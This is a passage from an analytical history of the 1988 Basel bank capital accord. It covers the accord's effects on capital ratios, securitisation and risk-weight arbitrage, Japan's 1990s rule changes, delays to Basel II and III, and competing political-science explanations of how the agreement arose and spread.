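| Own government's debt | 10% or 25%, depending on maturity | 0%, or a low weight if the country prefers |
| Foreign governments' debt | 100%, with an exception for local-currency lending | The same as own government's for the OECD group; otherwise 100%, with an exception for local-currency lending |
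| Home mortgages | 100% | 50% |
| Minimum | Not yet set | 8%, including at least 4% in Tier 1, by the end of 1992 |
| Legal status | Proposal for public comment in two countries | Endorsed by the G10 governors; not legally binding until each country adopts it |

The method of the US–UK agreement survived the bargaining best. The accord kept the weighted ratio, the five classes of risk and the conversion of guarantees and credit lines into equivalent loans. But most of this did not originate in Britain or the United States. France had weighted assets by risk before Britain did, the EEC had its own list of weights, and the Committee had published a paper on off-balance-sheet business in March 1986. The treatment of swaps is the clearest British and American invention that the other countries adopted, and even there they insisted on an alternative.

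The two countries had less success with the rules that decided which countries' banks would need to raise money. The definition of the strongest class of capital followed the Brussels formula, Japan was allowed to count part of its hidden reserves as Tier 2 capital, and the Committee reversed the treatment of lending to foreign governments because of the EEC's plans. The United States and Britain got the published minimum they had said they wanted, but the Committee chose the figure.

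The US–UK agreement affected the pace of the talks more than the terms. The Committee had worked on a common standard since 1984 without settling what counted as capital, but it published a complete draft eight months after the meeting at Gerzensee. The other members evidently preferred bargaining over the Anglo-American text to letting it become the standard in New York and London without them. In the negotiations, they changed many of the terms that would have burdened them most.

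## What the accord did, 1988 to 2026

Banks in the twelve countries that negotiated the accord held more capital in the 1990s than when their regulators signed it. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 research papers for the Basel Committee and compared the average capital ratios of each country's banks.

| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
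|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve countries | 9.3% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Lowest country | 6.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Highest country | 11.9% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| Spread between countries (standard deviation) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The average hardly moved before the 1992 deadline, but the lowest national figure rose by two percentage points and the highest fell slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if the minimum forced up the figures of the weakest banking systems and didn't affect the others. The rise after 1992 is harder to credit to the accord because every country's average was already above 8%. Banks in several countries were also unusually profitable in the mid-1990s, which made it easier to build up capital.

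Most banking systems raised their capital ratios without shrinking. Jackson and colleagues studied 96 cases, each covering one country in one year from 1989 to 1996. Capital rose in 92% of the cases, and both capital and weighted assets rose in 73%. The United States was an exception from 1989 to 1991, when its banks added capital and cut their weighted assets as the economy slowed. Some economists blamed the new rules for the shortage of credit, but the evidence is mixed. Growth in commercial property lending fell more at banks with high capital ratios than at banks with low ones, the opposite of what we would expect if capital rules were the cause.

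The accord's effect is also hard to separate from pressure by investors, who could compare banks more easily once they all reported the same ratio. In several studies, researchers tested whether banks near their minimum rebuilt capital faster than others. In one study of 94 British banks from 1989 to 1995, those under regulatory pressure raised their ratios by an extra 0.44 percentage points a quarter. American estimates for 1991 to 1993 range from two to eight percentage points a year, though a 1991 law also required American supervisors to act against weak banks. None of these studies had a comparison group of unregulated banks, and a weak bank might rebuild its capital without any rule. The accord probably raised capital at the weakest banks, but nobody has shown by how much.

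Even so, Kobrak and Troege find in their history *From Basel to bailouts* that the minimum capital requirement was too low to have prevented most of the bank failures of the 1980s. A bank that met the minimum exactly could have equity of 4 and Tier 2 capital of 4 against risk-weighted assets of 100. Losses of 4 would wipe out its shareholders. If half of the Tier 2 capital was subordinated debt, that half would protect depositors only once the bank had failed.

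### Riskier assets at the same weight

Because loans to all companies carried the same weight, a bank could earn more on the same capital by replacing strong borrowers with weaker ones, which pay more interest. The bank would become riskier, but its reported ratio would not change. Jackson and colleagues call this cherry-picking, the oldest way of getting round the rules.

Many banks found it cheaper to securitise loans, which means moving them to a separate company that sells bonds to investors. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a bank with loans of $200 and capital of $24, a ratio of 12%. It sells $42 of its loans to a separate company. The company raises $40 from investors and borrows the other $2 from the bank, on terms that repay the investors first, so the bank bears the first $2 of losses. If the loans are good, losses will rarely exceed $2, so the bank has kept nearly all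 of the risk it had before.

The rules treated this as a large reduction in risk. The bank had to hold capital equal to the whole $2, but none against the other $40. The bank could reduce its capital requirement further by having the separate company make the loans itself, because the $2 then counted as an ordinary loan.

| What the bank does with $42 of loans | Capital required for them | Bank's capital ratio |
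|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | $3.36 | 12.0% |
| Sells them and lends the company $2 | $2.00 | 13.9% |
| Has the company make them and lends it $2 | $0.16 | 15.0% |

A bank gained most by doing this with its safest loans, because the 8% requirement was furthest above their actual risk. Its capital ratio rose, but the loans left on its books were riskier on average.

By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages. On average, that was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. In Europe, new issues by banks and other companies rose from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997. Only part of this was avoidance of the capital rules, because banks also securitised loans to find cheaper or more varied funding.

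Other banks took advantage of the cutoffs between the accord's risk weights. A loan to a bank outside the OECD group had a weight of 20% if it was due within a year and 100% if it was due later. Jackson and colleagues compared countries with the same credit rating and found more short-term lending to those outside the group. The lower weight on short-term loans, a concession to these countries, therefore encouraged banks to lend to them in a form that lenders can quickly withdraw.

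It is much less clear whether banks became riskier overall. The Cato Institute cites "broad agreement" among regulators, market participants and academics that the risk weights had made the financial system less stable. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that had tried to measure the effect of capital rules on risk-taking, and thought neither was reliable. In one, which covered 219 banks in several member countries from 1987 to 1994, American banks' assets became more volatile whether or not the banks had raised their capital ratios, while Japanese banks' assets became less volatile. The recorded transactions are strong evidence that banks avoided the capital rules, but the evidence available in the 1990s did not establish that the accord left banks less safe than they would have been without it.

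### Did it level the playing field?

Shareholders in Japanese banks gained as the accord's terms became known, although they should have lost money if it had removed those banks' advantage. In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), John Wagster studied the shares of 57 banks in seven countries over eighteen announcements, from the US–UK agreement in January 1987 to the final text in July 1988. Wagster estimated that Japanese bank shareholders gained 31.63% beyond what the market's overall movement would predict. Shareholders elsewhere had no significant gain or loss.

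Wagster concluded that investors saw the accord as accepting the market share Japanese banks had already won and easing political hostility towards them. That fits the concession on hidden reserves, which let the banks keep part of their main source of extra capital.

The result is less certain than the precise figure suggests. In 1991, Wagster and two co-authors studied twelve announcements and 27 banks, and found that investors expected Canadian, British and American banks to suffer, American banks most of all. They detected no clear effect on Japanese banks. Another study found that the shares of 27 large American banks fell relative to the market when regulators announced the US–UK agreement. The 1996 study covered more banks and used a better statistical method, but it measured share prices over longer periods, which makes unrelated news more likely to affect the results. All of these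 studies measure what investors expected in 1987 and 1988, before the Tokyo stock market collapsed.

A common minimum could not equalise what banks paid for capital. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that equity in the late 1980s cost American banks 12.0% a year after inflation and Japanese banks 3.2%. With equity of 4 for every 100 of loans, an American bank would have to earn 0.48 a year for its shareholders and a Japanese bank only 0.13. This 0.35 difference is larger than the 0.21 that a bank saved by halving its capital in the earlier example, and requiring both banks to hold more equity would widen it. But the Japanese figure comes from a stock market boom, when investors paid very high prices for each yen of expected profit, so the advantage could not last once the boom ended.

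A common capital minimum reduces one source of unfairness, because a government's implicit promise to rescue a bank is worth less when the bank holds more capital. But the accord left in place the other national differences that Scott and Iwahara blamed for unequal competition between Japanese and US banks.

The options the accord left to national authorities seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Wagster, Kolari and Cooper (1996), in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord*, found that announcements about these options moved bank share prices but did not systematically favour any one country's banks. National averages for bank capital moved closer together by 1992, but by 1996 they were as far apart as in 1988. Some of that later spread came from banks and supervisors choosing to go well above the minimum. This does no harm to safety, but it meant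 that rivals again held different amounts of capital.

### How Japan met the standard in the 1990s

Japan's banks had relied on rising share prices to reach the 8% minimum, but prices fell from 1990. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, studied how banks responded as their unrealised gains shrank between 1990 and 1993. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to lend less and to issue more subordinated debt, which counted as Tier 2 capital.

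American borrowers felt some of this too. Research described by Jackson and colleagues found that Japanese banks with many bad loans cut their commercial property lending in California, New York and Illinois. The three states' property markets were in quite different condition, so weaker demand for loans is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers concluded that the cuts contributed to the decline in American construction in the 1990s.

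Japanese banks' bad domestic loans were a bigger problem than share prices. A bank is supposed to reduce its capital when it expects a borrower not to repay. Suppose a bank reports capital of 8 against weighted assets of 100, but has not recognised loan losses of 3. Its real capital is 5 and its real ratio is about 5.2%. Tamura's *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005) describes how Japan's lax rules on classifying loans and reserving against losses let banks overstate their ratios in this way. In September 2000 banks admitted to bad loans of 32.1 trillion yen, or 6.2% of their lending. A broader official category of doubtful loans came to 65.5 trillion yen.

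Yoshimasa Nishimura, who headed the Ministry of Finance's Banking Bureau from 1994 to 1996, later acknowledged that regulators had expected economic growth to restore the banks to health. They also feared that strict rules would make banks cut off struggling companies. According to Tamura, the Ministry also wanted to avoid interference from politicians, which admitting the size of the problem would have invited.

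Hokkaido Takushoku Bank reported a capital ratio of 9.34% in March 1997 and went bankrupt in November. Share prices fell, leaving several large banks with shares worth less than they had paid for them. Under the existing rules, they had to deduct such losses from Tier 1 capital. Banks began to cut lending, which hurt the small companies and builders that the governing Liberal Democratic Party depended on for support.

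The government responded by changing the rules before banks closed their accounts in March 1998:

- Banks could value their shares at the price they had paid, so that they no longer had to deduct unrealised losses. Sixteen of the nineteen largest banks chose to do so.
- Banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their land and buildings as Tier 2 capital. For the nineteen largest, these gains were worth 1.2 trillion yen.
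- Loans to securities firms now had a risk weight of 20%, and loans insured by credit guarantee associations 10%. Both had been 100%.

The table shows how the changes helped the four big city banks that would otherwise have missed the 8% minimum, using Tamura's figures for March 1998.

| Bank | Tier 1, old rules | Tier 1, new rules | Total, old rules | Total, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai-Ichi Kangyo | 3.76% | 4.63% | 7.51% | 9.09% |
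| Sakura | 3.81% | 4.56% | 7.62% | 9.13% |
| Fuji | 3.65% | 4.79% | 7.29% | 9.41% |
| Asahi | 3.72% | 4.69% | 7.44% | 9.39% |

All four were also below the 4% minimum for Tier 1. Under the old rules each was at or near the limit on Tier 2 capital, so any rise in Tier 1 raised total capital by roughly twice as much. Fuji's Tier 1 ratio rose by 1.14 percentage points and its total ratio by 2.12, though the bank raised no money from the changes.

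The new rule on land did not clearly break the accord, which accepted revaluation reserves as Tier 2 capital, and British banks had long counted gains on their premises. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) nonetheless treats the rule as a departure from international requirements. Valuing shares at cost is harder to defend. The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported a capital ratio of 10.32% under the new rules and failed seven months later.

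Japan also tightened some rules in 1998. It made banks deduct their holdings of each other's shares from their capital and include more of their subsidiaries in their accounts. It had resisted the deduction in the negotiations. Tamura thinks these steps reduced capital ratios by much less than the lenient ones raised them. The government also put about 9.3 trillion yen of public money into the banks in March 1998 and March 1999, which gave them real capital.

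The accord gave the other members no means of punishing Japan for any of this. The American government mainly pressed Tokyo to rescue its banks quickly, because it feared their collapse would spread to Wall Street. The rating agencies were more critical. Standard & Poor's publicly objected to the new way of valuing shares, and the agencies kept downgrading Japanese banks. The downgrades made borrowing more expensive for the banks but did not stop politicians from relaxing the rules. From September 2001 banks had to value their shares at market prices again, and a law passed that November limited their shareholdings to the amount of their capital. Tamura still found little sign in 2005 that the banks' reported ratios reflected the true state of their loans.

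### More than a hundred countries

About 100 countries had put the accord into effect by 1999, according to Jackson and colleagues, although only twelve had taken part in the talks. The accord itself gave the others little reason to adopt it, because it gave favourable risk weights to the OECD group whatever capital rules its members applied. A Thai bank, for example, did not get a better risk weight by meeting the 8% standard.

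Banks had more to gain from the good opinion of lenders and rating agencies. Tamura notes that international banks knew they could lose their credit rating and their reputation abroad if their capital ratio was low. Governments of the main financial centres also pressed countries with weak regulation to improve it, since a banking crisis there might spread to their own banks. Political economists who have tried to explain the accord disagree over how much of this pressure came from markets and how much was political.

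The IMF could make adopting the accord a condition of emergency loans. In December 1997, South Korea, which had no part in writing the accord, needed such loans and promised the IMF a timetable for all Korean banks to meet the Basel standard. Korean regulators later gained the power to suspend a bank whose capital ratio fell below 2%. This threshold was stricter than the one in Japan, which had helped write the accord but where a bank's ratio ordinarily had to fall below zero before regulators could suspend it.

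Japan's case also shows why the count of a hundred adopting countries can mislead. A government can easily copy the 8% minimum into its rules, but the ratio means little unless supervisors make banks recognise their losses. Japan failed to do this for most of a decade despite its large and expert bureaucracy, so some of the other adopters probably did no better.

### Basel II and American delay

In June 2004 the Basel Committee agreed on a replacement, Basel II, which it hoped would bring risk weights closer to actual risk. National regulators could choose among three methods. The simplest set fixed weights based on borrowers' ratings from credit rating agencies. The other two let a bank use its own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default and, in the most advanced version, how much the bank would then lose. A formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement meant to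 cover all but the worst 0.1% of possible outcomes over a year.

This answered the complaint that a loan to General Motors required as much capital as a loan to a much weaker company. But a bank could now reduce its own capital requirement by estimating its risks optimistically. In *Basel II*, Kane (2006) expected most banks to do so to some degree. The Committee's own trial calculations produced widely different requirements for similar banks, so the new rules also put competitive equality at risk.

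The United States pushed harder than any other country for a common standard in the 1980s, but it repeatedly delayed Basel II. Kane attributes the delay to the way regulators negotiate. Before going to Basel, each regulator gives the main interest groups at home some idea of what to expect, and these expectations may conflict. The conflicts emerge only when the regulator returns with a text. American negotiators did not need Congress to approve the agreement, but banks and other agencies that disliked it could ask congressional committees to intervene, and they won changes this way.

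The American agencies' final Basel II rule, issued in December 2007, was compulsory only for the largest, most internationally active banks. Other American banks stayed on rules derived from the 1988 accord. The European Union, which then included Britain, had written Basel II into law in 2006 for all its banks. Britain and the United States, which had agreed a common measure of capital in 1987, were now using different ones for most of their banks. Few outside the United States could object effectively, because Basel II, as Kane puts it, "asks rather than forces" regulators to cooperate.

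American regulators had a good reason to hold back if they thought that banks' own models would set capital too low, so their caution was not simply bad faith. The 2008 financial crisis gave the doubters a strong argument.

### The last part of Basel III

After the crisis, the Basel Committee raised its requirements in a series of agreements known as Basel III. The last part, from December 2017, limits how much banks can reduce their required capital by using their own models. A bank's weighted assets must eventually be at least 72.5% of the figure the standard method would give. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 50, the bank must use 72.5. At a requirement of 8%, it then needs capital of 5.8 instead of 4.

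The American agencies published their version in 2023, and the banks fiercely opposed it. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC withdrew it and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*. Large banks were still pressing for changes that June, according to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would help banks plan their capital. The United States had not yet put the last part of the Basel agreement into force, almost nine years after it was reached.

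In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, postponed its rules by a year, to January 2027, to wait for American plans to become clearer. In 1987 the two countries had acted together before others did, but this time British regulators were unwilling to move far ahead of the United States, for much the same reason American banks had once given for opposing stricter rules at home.

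The European Union applied most of the package from January 2025 without waiting for the United States. But it twice postponed the rules on banks' trading in securities and derivatives, eventually to January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face stricter requirements than their American rivals. Large European and American banks compete directly in trading, and the EU thought these rules would lose its banks more business than any other part of the package.

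## Explanations from 1989 to 2001: shared danger, market power or market pressure

The European Union postponed its trading rules because it feared that banks under looser foreign rules would win business. American banks had opposed a stricter capital rule in 1986 for much the same reason. That fear is one half of the regulator's dilemma. Kapstein (1989) used the dilemma to explain the accord in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, a year after the final text appeared.

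Political scientists have argued ever since about how twelve countries got out of the dilemma. By 2001 they had produced four main accounts, which differ on whether the accord made all twelve countries better off and whether governments or markets did more to spread it.

### The regulator's dilemma

Kapstein assumes that regulators want safe banks, because the failure of one international bank can bring down others. He also assumes that they want their own country's banks to win business, because governments like to attract investment to their financial industry.

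A bank with less capital can charge its customers less, so a government can help its banks compete by relaxing its capital rules. Other governments then have a reason to relax theirs, and all of them may end up with weaker banks and no lasting advantage. Kapstein calls this "competitive deregulation".

In Kapstein's account, three things together let regulators escape. Banks had invented so many new instruments since the early 1970s that national rules no longer worked well. Regulators had come to share beliefs about causes and effects, which the political scientist Ernst Haas called consensual knowledge. And two powerful states, the United States and Britain, took the lead.

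The record partly supports the claim about knowledge, because the Basel Committee's other members already accepted most of the method in the US–UK agreement when the two countries announced it.

But shared knowledge does not explain the timing. The members had most of it in early 1986, when the talks were deadlocked, and better figures had made agreement harder. Between then and December 1987, regulators learned little new about bank risk. The main change was that the United States made a deal with Britain, and then the two made one with Japan.

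Kapstein's later work puts more weight on power. According to *Between power and purpose* (1992), central bankers all saw that panic at a single international bank might become a worldwide disaster, but they did not at first agree on what to do. The article attributes the common standard to American and British power and a purpose the two countries shared. It does not claim that central bankers formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose common beliefs shape policy.

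Later writing largely supports the dilemma itself. In *Architects of Stability?*, a set of comments on a later paper by Kapstein, Goodhart rejects the suggestion that large banks drove the Basel rules. He thinks regulators had their own reasons for wanting more capital, but he agrees with Kapstein that banks would not accept higher requirements without protection from foreign competitors. *The ‘ebb and flow’ of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking* notes that researchers still use the same idea to explain cooperation between American and European bank regulators.

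Kapstein's account leaves unclear whether the two countries used their power to lead the others towards something everyone wanted or to force on them something they did not want.

### Moving the cost to Japanese banks

Oatley and Nabors argue that the accord rested on coercion. They think it offered no joint gains, and that American politicians designed it to take income from Japanese banks and give it to American ones. Most theories of international cooperation assume instead that governments sign agreements because every member gains.

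Their explanation starts with the debt crisis. The nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil 140% of their capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. A bank in that position would lose all its capital if it got back only $40 of every $140 it had lent. The IMF wanted to increase its resources by 47% to help the debtors pay, and the American share was $8.4 billion. Voters did not want to rescue the banks for nothing, so Congress demanded stricter regulation in return. The banks replied that stricter rules would put them at a disadvantage against Japanese competitors.

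An international standard offered politicians a way to satisfy both voters and American banks. Voters would get better-capitalised banks. American banks would have to hold more capital, but their Japanese rivals would have to raise even more, and the business that American banks won back would offset the cost.

This does not explain why Japan would sign. Oatley and Nabors answer that the United States took away the option of keeping the old rules. To use invented numbers, suppose that Japan values the old rules at 10, the common standard at 7, and exclusion from New York and London at 3. Japan keeps the old rules if it can choose freely. But if the United States makes access to its market depend on the new standard, Japan has to choose between 7 and 3, so it signs and is 3 worse off than before. If this is what happened, Japan's signature does not show that Japan gained.

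Oatley also denies that there was an international problem to solve. Each government could regulate its own banks, and governments could agree on who should supervise and insure a multinational bank without adopting common capital rules. In Oatley's view, governments wanted common rules only because banks complained about unequal costs.

This is probably wrong, because banks lend so much to each other. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, reports that claims on other banks averaged about 58% of total assets between 1983 and 1997 for banks in countries that report to the BIS. The failure of a weak bank in Tokyo could therefore hurt banks in New York, however well American regulators supervised them. The United States stood to gain from better-capitalised Japanese banks even if American banks won no customers from them. Japan had the same interest in American banks,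 several of which were in worse trouble.

Oatley also writes that Congress made higher American requirements depend on an international agreement, but the Act of 1983 set no such condition. The agencies then proposed a stricter measure in January 1986 without a foreign commitment. Both steps suggest that Congress and the agencies wanted safer banks for their own sake. But the banks' opposition helps explain why the agencies sought foreign partners later that year.

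The account is weakest on Japan. There is little direct evidence of a market-access threat, and in the broadest study of share prices, Japanese bank shareholders gained as the terms became known. Oatley and Nabors could reply that the Americans meant to redistribute income and failed, because Japan won the right to count some of its hidden reserves. But if the United States had left Japan with no alternative, it would not have needed to make such a valuable concession.

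### When other countries want to copy

Simmons agrees with Oatley and Nabors that power in international finance is very unequal, but thinks markets were the main reason the rules spread. In Simmons's account, the dominant financial centre is the United States, usually together with Britain. Its market is so large that its regulators can choose rules to suit conditions at home. It also has influence in international bodies. Americans and Britons chaired the Basel Committee for nineteen of its first twenty-seven years, and nobody from Japan, West Germany, France or Switzerland had chaired it by 2001.

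Once the dominant centre has changed its rules, what happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the change or by refusing to, and on how much the dominant centre suffers if they refuse. Simmons gives an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal would badly harm the centre** | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body offers advice and training | Money laundering: the centre applies political pressure, through a body that inspects and punishes |
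| **Refusal would do the centre little harm** | Company accounts: markets spread the rule, and the international body is weak | Sharing information about securities fraud: little common regulation, and a passive international body |

Bank capital belongs in the top left. Banks lend to each other in large amounts but cannot easily judge each other's strength, so they rely on simple signs. Once the main financial centres had adopted a capital standard, a bank that did not meet it looked suspect. Bernard Fraser, governor of Australia's central bank, said in 1995 that countries that did not follow the G10 risked having their banks seen as "somewhat inferior institutions". The United States also had reason to care, because a weak foreign bank could spread its losses to American ones. Simmons would therefore expect the BIS to help other countries adopt the standard without forcing them, and the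 BIS did mostly run conferences and training courses.

Governments had the opposite incentive on money laundering. A country that keeps its banks' records secret attracts more money as other countries give up secrecy. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated money laundering as a crime. Two years later Congress passed a law that explicitly threatened foreign banks' access to the American market. Congress told the Treasury to negotiate with other countries so that their banks would record cash deposits above $10,000. If a bank refused, the president could bar it from the American payment-clearing system.

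The threat achieved little. The Treasury disliked it, and American officials feared that other countries would retaliate or build their own clearing systems. The United States then worked through the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989, whose members inspect each other's laws. The Task Force could expel a member and urge banks to avoid countries with very weak laws. Turkey changed its laws significantly under this pressure, but most countries still rejected American-style reporting of large cash transactions.

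American accounting rules spread without such pressure. American regulators required any company listing shares in New York to report under American rules. Daimler-Benz, the German carmaker, reported a profit of 615 million marks for 1993 under German rules and a loss of 1.8 billion under American ones. Other European companies adopted the American rules or similar ones to gain access to American investors. The United States lost little if a company in Germany used German rules, so it gave little support to the committee drafting international accounting standards.

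Simmons's explanation fits information sharing about securities fraud worst. Foreign regulators had little reason to hand over confidential records, and Simmons thought the harm to the United States was small, so the explanation predicts little cooperation. But by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements. Simmons concedes that she probably underestimated the harm.

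This account explains the accord's spread beyond the Basel Committee quite well. In a 1994 BIS survey, all 129 countries had some kind of capital requirement, and 92% said they weighted assets by risk much as the accord did. Simmons acknowledges that these figures may be exaggerated. Quillin also finds that the standard reached more than a hundred countries with no means of enforcement and no systematic political campaign. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), a study of poorer countries, finds that large banks and regulators there favour international standards partly to improve their reputation with foreign investors and regulators.

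Not all of these countries chose freely. Ward (2002) argues that policymakers in developing countries had "little choice" but to adopt at least part of Basel II, the accord's successor, although it relied on markets and supervisors that fail more often in those countries. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia was borrowing from the IMF when it promised to raise its banks' capital to the accord's 8% minimum, at an estimated cost of nearly 15% of a year's national output. A government in that position faces pressure from both investors and official lenders, and Simmons does not show how to separate the two.

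The account works much less well for the twelve countries that wrote the accord. Simmons describes American regulators as "unconditional" first movers, who set their rules whatever others do, and says that negotiations after such a move are "merely splitting hairs". But the American agencies shelved their 1986 proposal when their banks objected, and delayed their final rules until more countries had joined. They also gave way on hidden reserves and several other parts of the definition of capital. These terms were much more than details, because they decided whose banks would have to raise money.

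Markets were not demanding more capital from Japanese banks in 1987 either. Moody's gave nine of them its top rating while their capital ratios were far below those of British banks. Lenders could compare banks' capital more easily once regulators had published a common measure, so market pressure was partly a result of the accord.

Tamura adds that Simmons's explanation doesn't fit Japan in the 1990s. Japanese banks were under heavy market pressure then, so Simmons would expect Japan to apply the standard properly. Instead the government relaxed its accounting rules so that banks could report capital ratios of 8%. A country that wants a reputation for meeting a standard can try to get it without fully complying, as long as outsiders find compliance hard to check. In this case, the rating agencies noticed and downgraded the banks anyway.

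### How many states are enough

Genschel and Plümper ask how many states have to act together before cooperation is worthwhile. They point out that international regulation faces two problems: outsiders can undercut the members, which is a reason to include more states, and governments disagree about the rules, which is a reason to include fewer.

Their solution is a "core group", this account's term for the smallest set of states that gains from cooperating even if no other state joins. Governments that favour a standard can start without the ones that object if the core group is small, but if it is large they need some of the objectors, who can then block the agreement.

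Sometimes one state can set a standard alone. California adopted strict rules on car emissions, and manufacturers met them because they wanted to sell cars there. Genschel and Plümper take this example from the political scientist David Vogel, who called it the California effect. The opposite is the Delaware effect, named after the state that won the competition to offer American companies the most lenient rules for incorporation.

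Genschel and Plümper identify the United States, Britain and Japan as the core group for bank capital. Large-scale lending depends on expert staff, plentiful funding and other banks nearby, so it is concentrated in a few cities and hard to move. A bank might leave New York to escape a strict rule, but no international bank could do without New York, London and Tokyo all at once. The three governments could therefore raise their requirements together without losing much business to other countries.

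The spread of cooperation then depends on whether joining becomes more attractive as others join, which it did with bank capital. Rating agencies began to judge banks by the accord's ratio, and banks that fell short had to pay more to borrow from other banks. Governments outside the Basel Committee adopted the standard so that their banks could show they met it. Australia, Norway, Spain and Turkey were among the first, and Hong Kong, Singapore and China followed later. Genschel and Plümper stress that nobody planned this. The Committee's members saw the accord as a safety rule that would raise costs and did not expect outsiders to adopt it voluntarily.

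### The European tax on interest

Genschel and Plümper compare the accord with a failed attempt in the same years to set a minimum tax on interest. In 1988 the members of the European Economic Community agreed to let money move freely across their borders. France and Italy feared that savers would move their money to countries that did not tax interest. In February 1989 the European Commission proposed that every member impose a withholding tax of at least 15% on interest. Banks and other borrowers would deduct the tax before paying savers.

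A saver with 1,000 on deposit at 8% would earn 80, and the tax would take 12. If one country had no such tax, the saver could move the money there and receive the full 80. The saver might still owe tax at home, but the home authorities would struggle to find the account.

Luxembourg did not tax interest in this way and refused to start, saying that the money would leave the Community. Britain denied that governments needed to coordinate their taxes. The Netherlands preferred to make banks report their customers' interest to the tax authorities. West Germany had introduced its own 10% tax in January 1989. Investors had begun moving money abroad as soon as the government announced the tax, and in April the government decided to abolish it. Finance ministers dropped the European plan in May.

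The countries that wanted to tax interest then found it hard to do so alone. In 1990 Belgium cut its rate from 25% to 10% to stop money flowing to Luxembourg. The cut cost the government an estimated 0.9% of national output in the first year. Germany tried again in 1993 with a 30% tax. It expected to collect 24 billion marks that year but collected 11 billion. Belgium and Germany relaunched the European plan together, and it failed again.

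No small group of countries could have solved this problem. Taking a deposit requires much less expertise than making a large loan, and banks in almost any country can do it. If Germany, Belgium, France and Italy had all taxed interest, savers could have moved their money to Luxembourg, or to Switzerland or the Channel Islands if Luxembourg had joined too. Each country that joined would also have made the remaining havens more profitable by leaving them with fewer competitors.

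The European Union did adopt a directive on savings income in 2003, six years after Genschel and Plümper wrote. As their argument would lead us to expect, the directive would take effect only if Switzerland and several other havens outside the EU took equivalent measures.

### Ten states in numbers

Genschel and Plümper draw their argument as two curves, one for the payoff from cooperating and one for the payoff from staying out, but they give no numbers, and nobody has measured the real payoffs. An example with ten identical states and made-up numbers shows how the argument works.

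In both cases, a state that stays out benefits from the other states' efforts and bears no cost, so its payoff is *n*, the number of other states that cooperate. A state that cooperates gets 1.5*n* − 2 in the bank capital case and 0.8*n* − 4 in the tax case.

| Other states cooperating | Stay out (either case) | Cooperate on bank capital | Cooperate on the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
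| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 11.5 | 3.2 |

If no state cooperates on bank capital, each gets a payoff of 0. If two states cooperate, each has one partner and gets −0.5, less than if neither had cooperated. If three cooperate, each has two partners and gets 1, so three states are a viable core group.

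The fourth state would get 2.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it needs a concession or threat worth at least 0.5 to join. The fifth gets 4 either way. The sixth gets 5.5 by joining and 5 by staying out, so it joins voluntarily, as does every state after it.

The core group is fragile at first, when it has only three members. Each gets 1 but would get 2 if it left and the other two carried on. Those two would then get −0.5 each and would probably give up, so a member that thinks ahead may stay. The gain from leaving falls to 0.5 with four members and disappears with five.

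In the tax case, six states must cooperate for members to break even, and seven for them to gain. The temptation to leave also grows with the group. A member of a group of six gets 0 and could get 5 by leaving. When all ten cooperate, each gets 3.2 and could get 9 by leaving, a difference of 5.8. Every state would prefer a tax in all ten countries to no tax anywhere, but would most like to be the only one without it.

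### Was the core group two or three?

The example shows a problem with Genschel and Plümper's account of 1987. They say that the core group needed Japan, but also that Japan gave in partly because it feared what the United States and Britain would do without it. If two states lose by cooperating alone, Japan could have refused and waited for them to give up.

Both claims can be true if the market-access threat changed the payoffs. If the United States and Britain had applied their standard to every foreign bank in New York and London, their own banks would have faced less unfair competition, and two states might have been enough. Volcker remembered that he and the British meant to go ahead anyway. But the American agencies waited for other countries before finalizing their rules, as we would expect if they thought two states were too few.

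The model also treats all states as identical, so any three of the ten could form the core. In banking, the core had to be the three states with the largest financial centres. One of them, Japan, had banks with very little capital by the American and British measure. Japan had to make the largest adjustment, and it got the definition of capital changed before it agreed. The model can't represent such a change, because it treats the standard as fixed and states can only accept or refuse it.

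Genschel and Plümper's two cases are well matched in size and voting rules. The Community and the Basel Committee had about the same number of members and both needed everyone's consent, so neither factor can explain why the capital rules succeeded and the tax failed. But central bankers and supervisors settled the capital rules largely in private, while finance ministers had to defend a new tax to the voters who would pay it. The tax might have failed for that reason even if the core group had been small.

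All four accounts treat Japan mainly as a country that others had to persuade, press or outmanoeuvre. Japan's Ministry of Finance had been trying since 1981 to make the country's banks hold more capital. If the ministry saw the American and British proposal as a way to finally succeed, Japan, the third member of the core group, needed less pressure than its banks' complaints suggested.

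## Explanations from 2004 on: what regulators wanted at home

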